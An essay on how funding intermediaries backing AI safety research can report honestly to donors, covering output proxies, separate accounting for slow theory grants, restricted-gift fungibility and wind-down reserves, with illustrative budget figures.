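Many donors give through intermediaries, such as funds that pool their money and choose the grants. An intermediary has to keep donors interested in work that may show no results for years, and could be tempted to make slow research sound quicker than it is. Ebrahim suggests donors ask whether an organisation is open about what it can reasonably deliver, what it holds itself accountable for, and how much progress it has made.

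Other charities can sometimes estimate their eventual effects from their outputs. Ebrahim writes in Alliance magazine that the investment fund Acumen counts mosquito nets because earlier research links nets to less malaria. Robin Hood, a foundation that fights poverty in New York, uses studies that link test scores to graduation and graduation to later income. It treats the resulting estimates as placeholders until better research appears.

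No comparable research links a paper on alignment theory to a lower chance of catastrophe. If an intermediary multiplied the number of papers by a guessed effect, donors would see a precise figure that depended almost entirely on the guess. ARC's director estimates that the group's work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI taking over from, say, 20% to 19.6%. An intermediary can pass this on as one person's opinion and explain the director's reasoning, but shouldn't include it in a total for risk reduction.

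An intermediary can truthfully report where the money went, what each group tried and dropped, and which of its own predictions came true. For example, it could write that it spent $2.4 million on three theory groups, that none has made any AI system safer yet, and that probably none ever will. It could add that one group can now precisely state a problem it could only describe vaguely a year earlier, that another has abandoned its main idea, and that reviewers disagree about the third. Donors may find this less exciting than a list of breakthroughs, but they can decide whether it is what they agreed to pay for.

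The intermediary should also look for effects across the whole field, since no single grantee can do this. Ebrahim and Rangan argue that funders are best placed to measure such effects. For instance, the intermediary could commission a study every three years of which safety methods AI companies use and what research those methods came from, whether or not it funded that research. It should set the money aside in advance. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that plans over 20 years, intended to carry out long-term evaluations but hadn't done any when Ebrahim wrote about it.

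A mixed portfolio can give donors some visible results while they wait for the slower research. Suppose an intermediary spends $10 million a year, with $5 million for tests and datasets, $2.6 million for software and interpretability, and $2.4 million for the three theory groups. Within a year, donors could see finished tests and learn who uses them. This would show that the intermediary can manage quick projects, but it would be weak evidence that it has chosen the right theorists.

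The two kinds of work therefore need separate accounts. If 18 of 20 quick projects deliver what they promised and none of four slow ones has succeeded yet, an overall success rate of 75% is accurate but misleading. Donors might think the slow projects are doing fairly well, or that all four have failed, when it is too early to tell. Before donors give, the intermediary should tell them how much will go to slow work and when it expects the next real evidence.

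Donors who restrict their gifts to quick projects may still end up increasing funding for slow ones, because the intermediary can move its unrestricted money. If someone gives $1 million for capability tests, the intermediary could move $1 million of its unrestricted money from tests to theory. Total spending on tests would stay the same, and spending on theory would rise by $1 million. The intermediary should either promise not to do this or tell the donor that it might.

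The intermediary also needs a reserve in case donors lose patience. Giving each of the three theory groups a year's notice and wind-down money would cost $3 million, or 30% of the intermediary's yearly budget. Donors may dislike leaving that much money unspent, but without it the intermediary can't honestly promise researchers that their funding won't suddenly stop.
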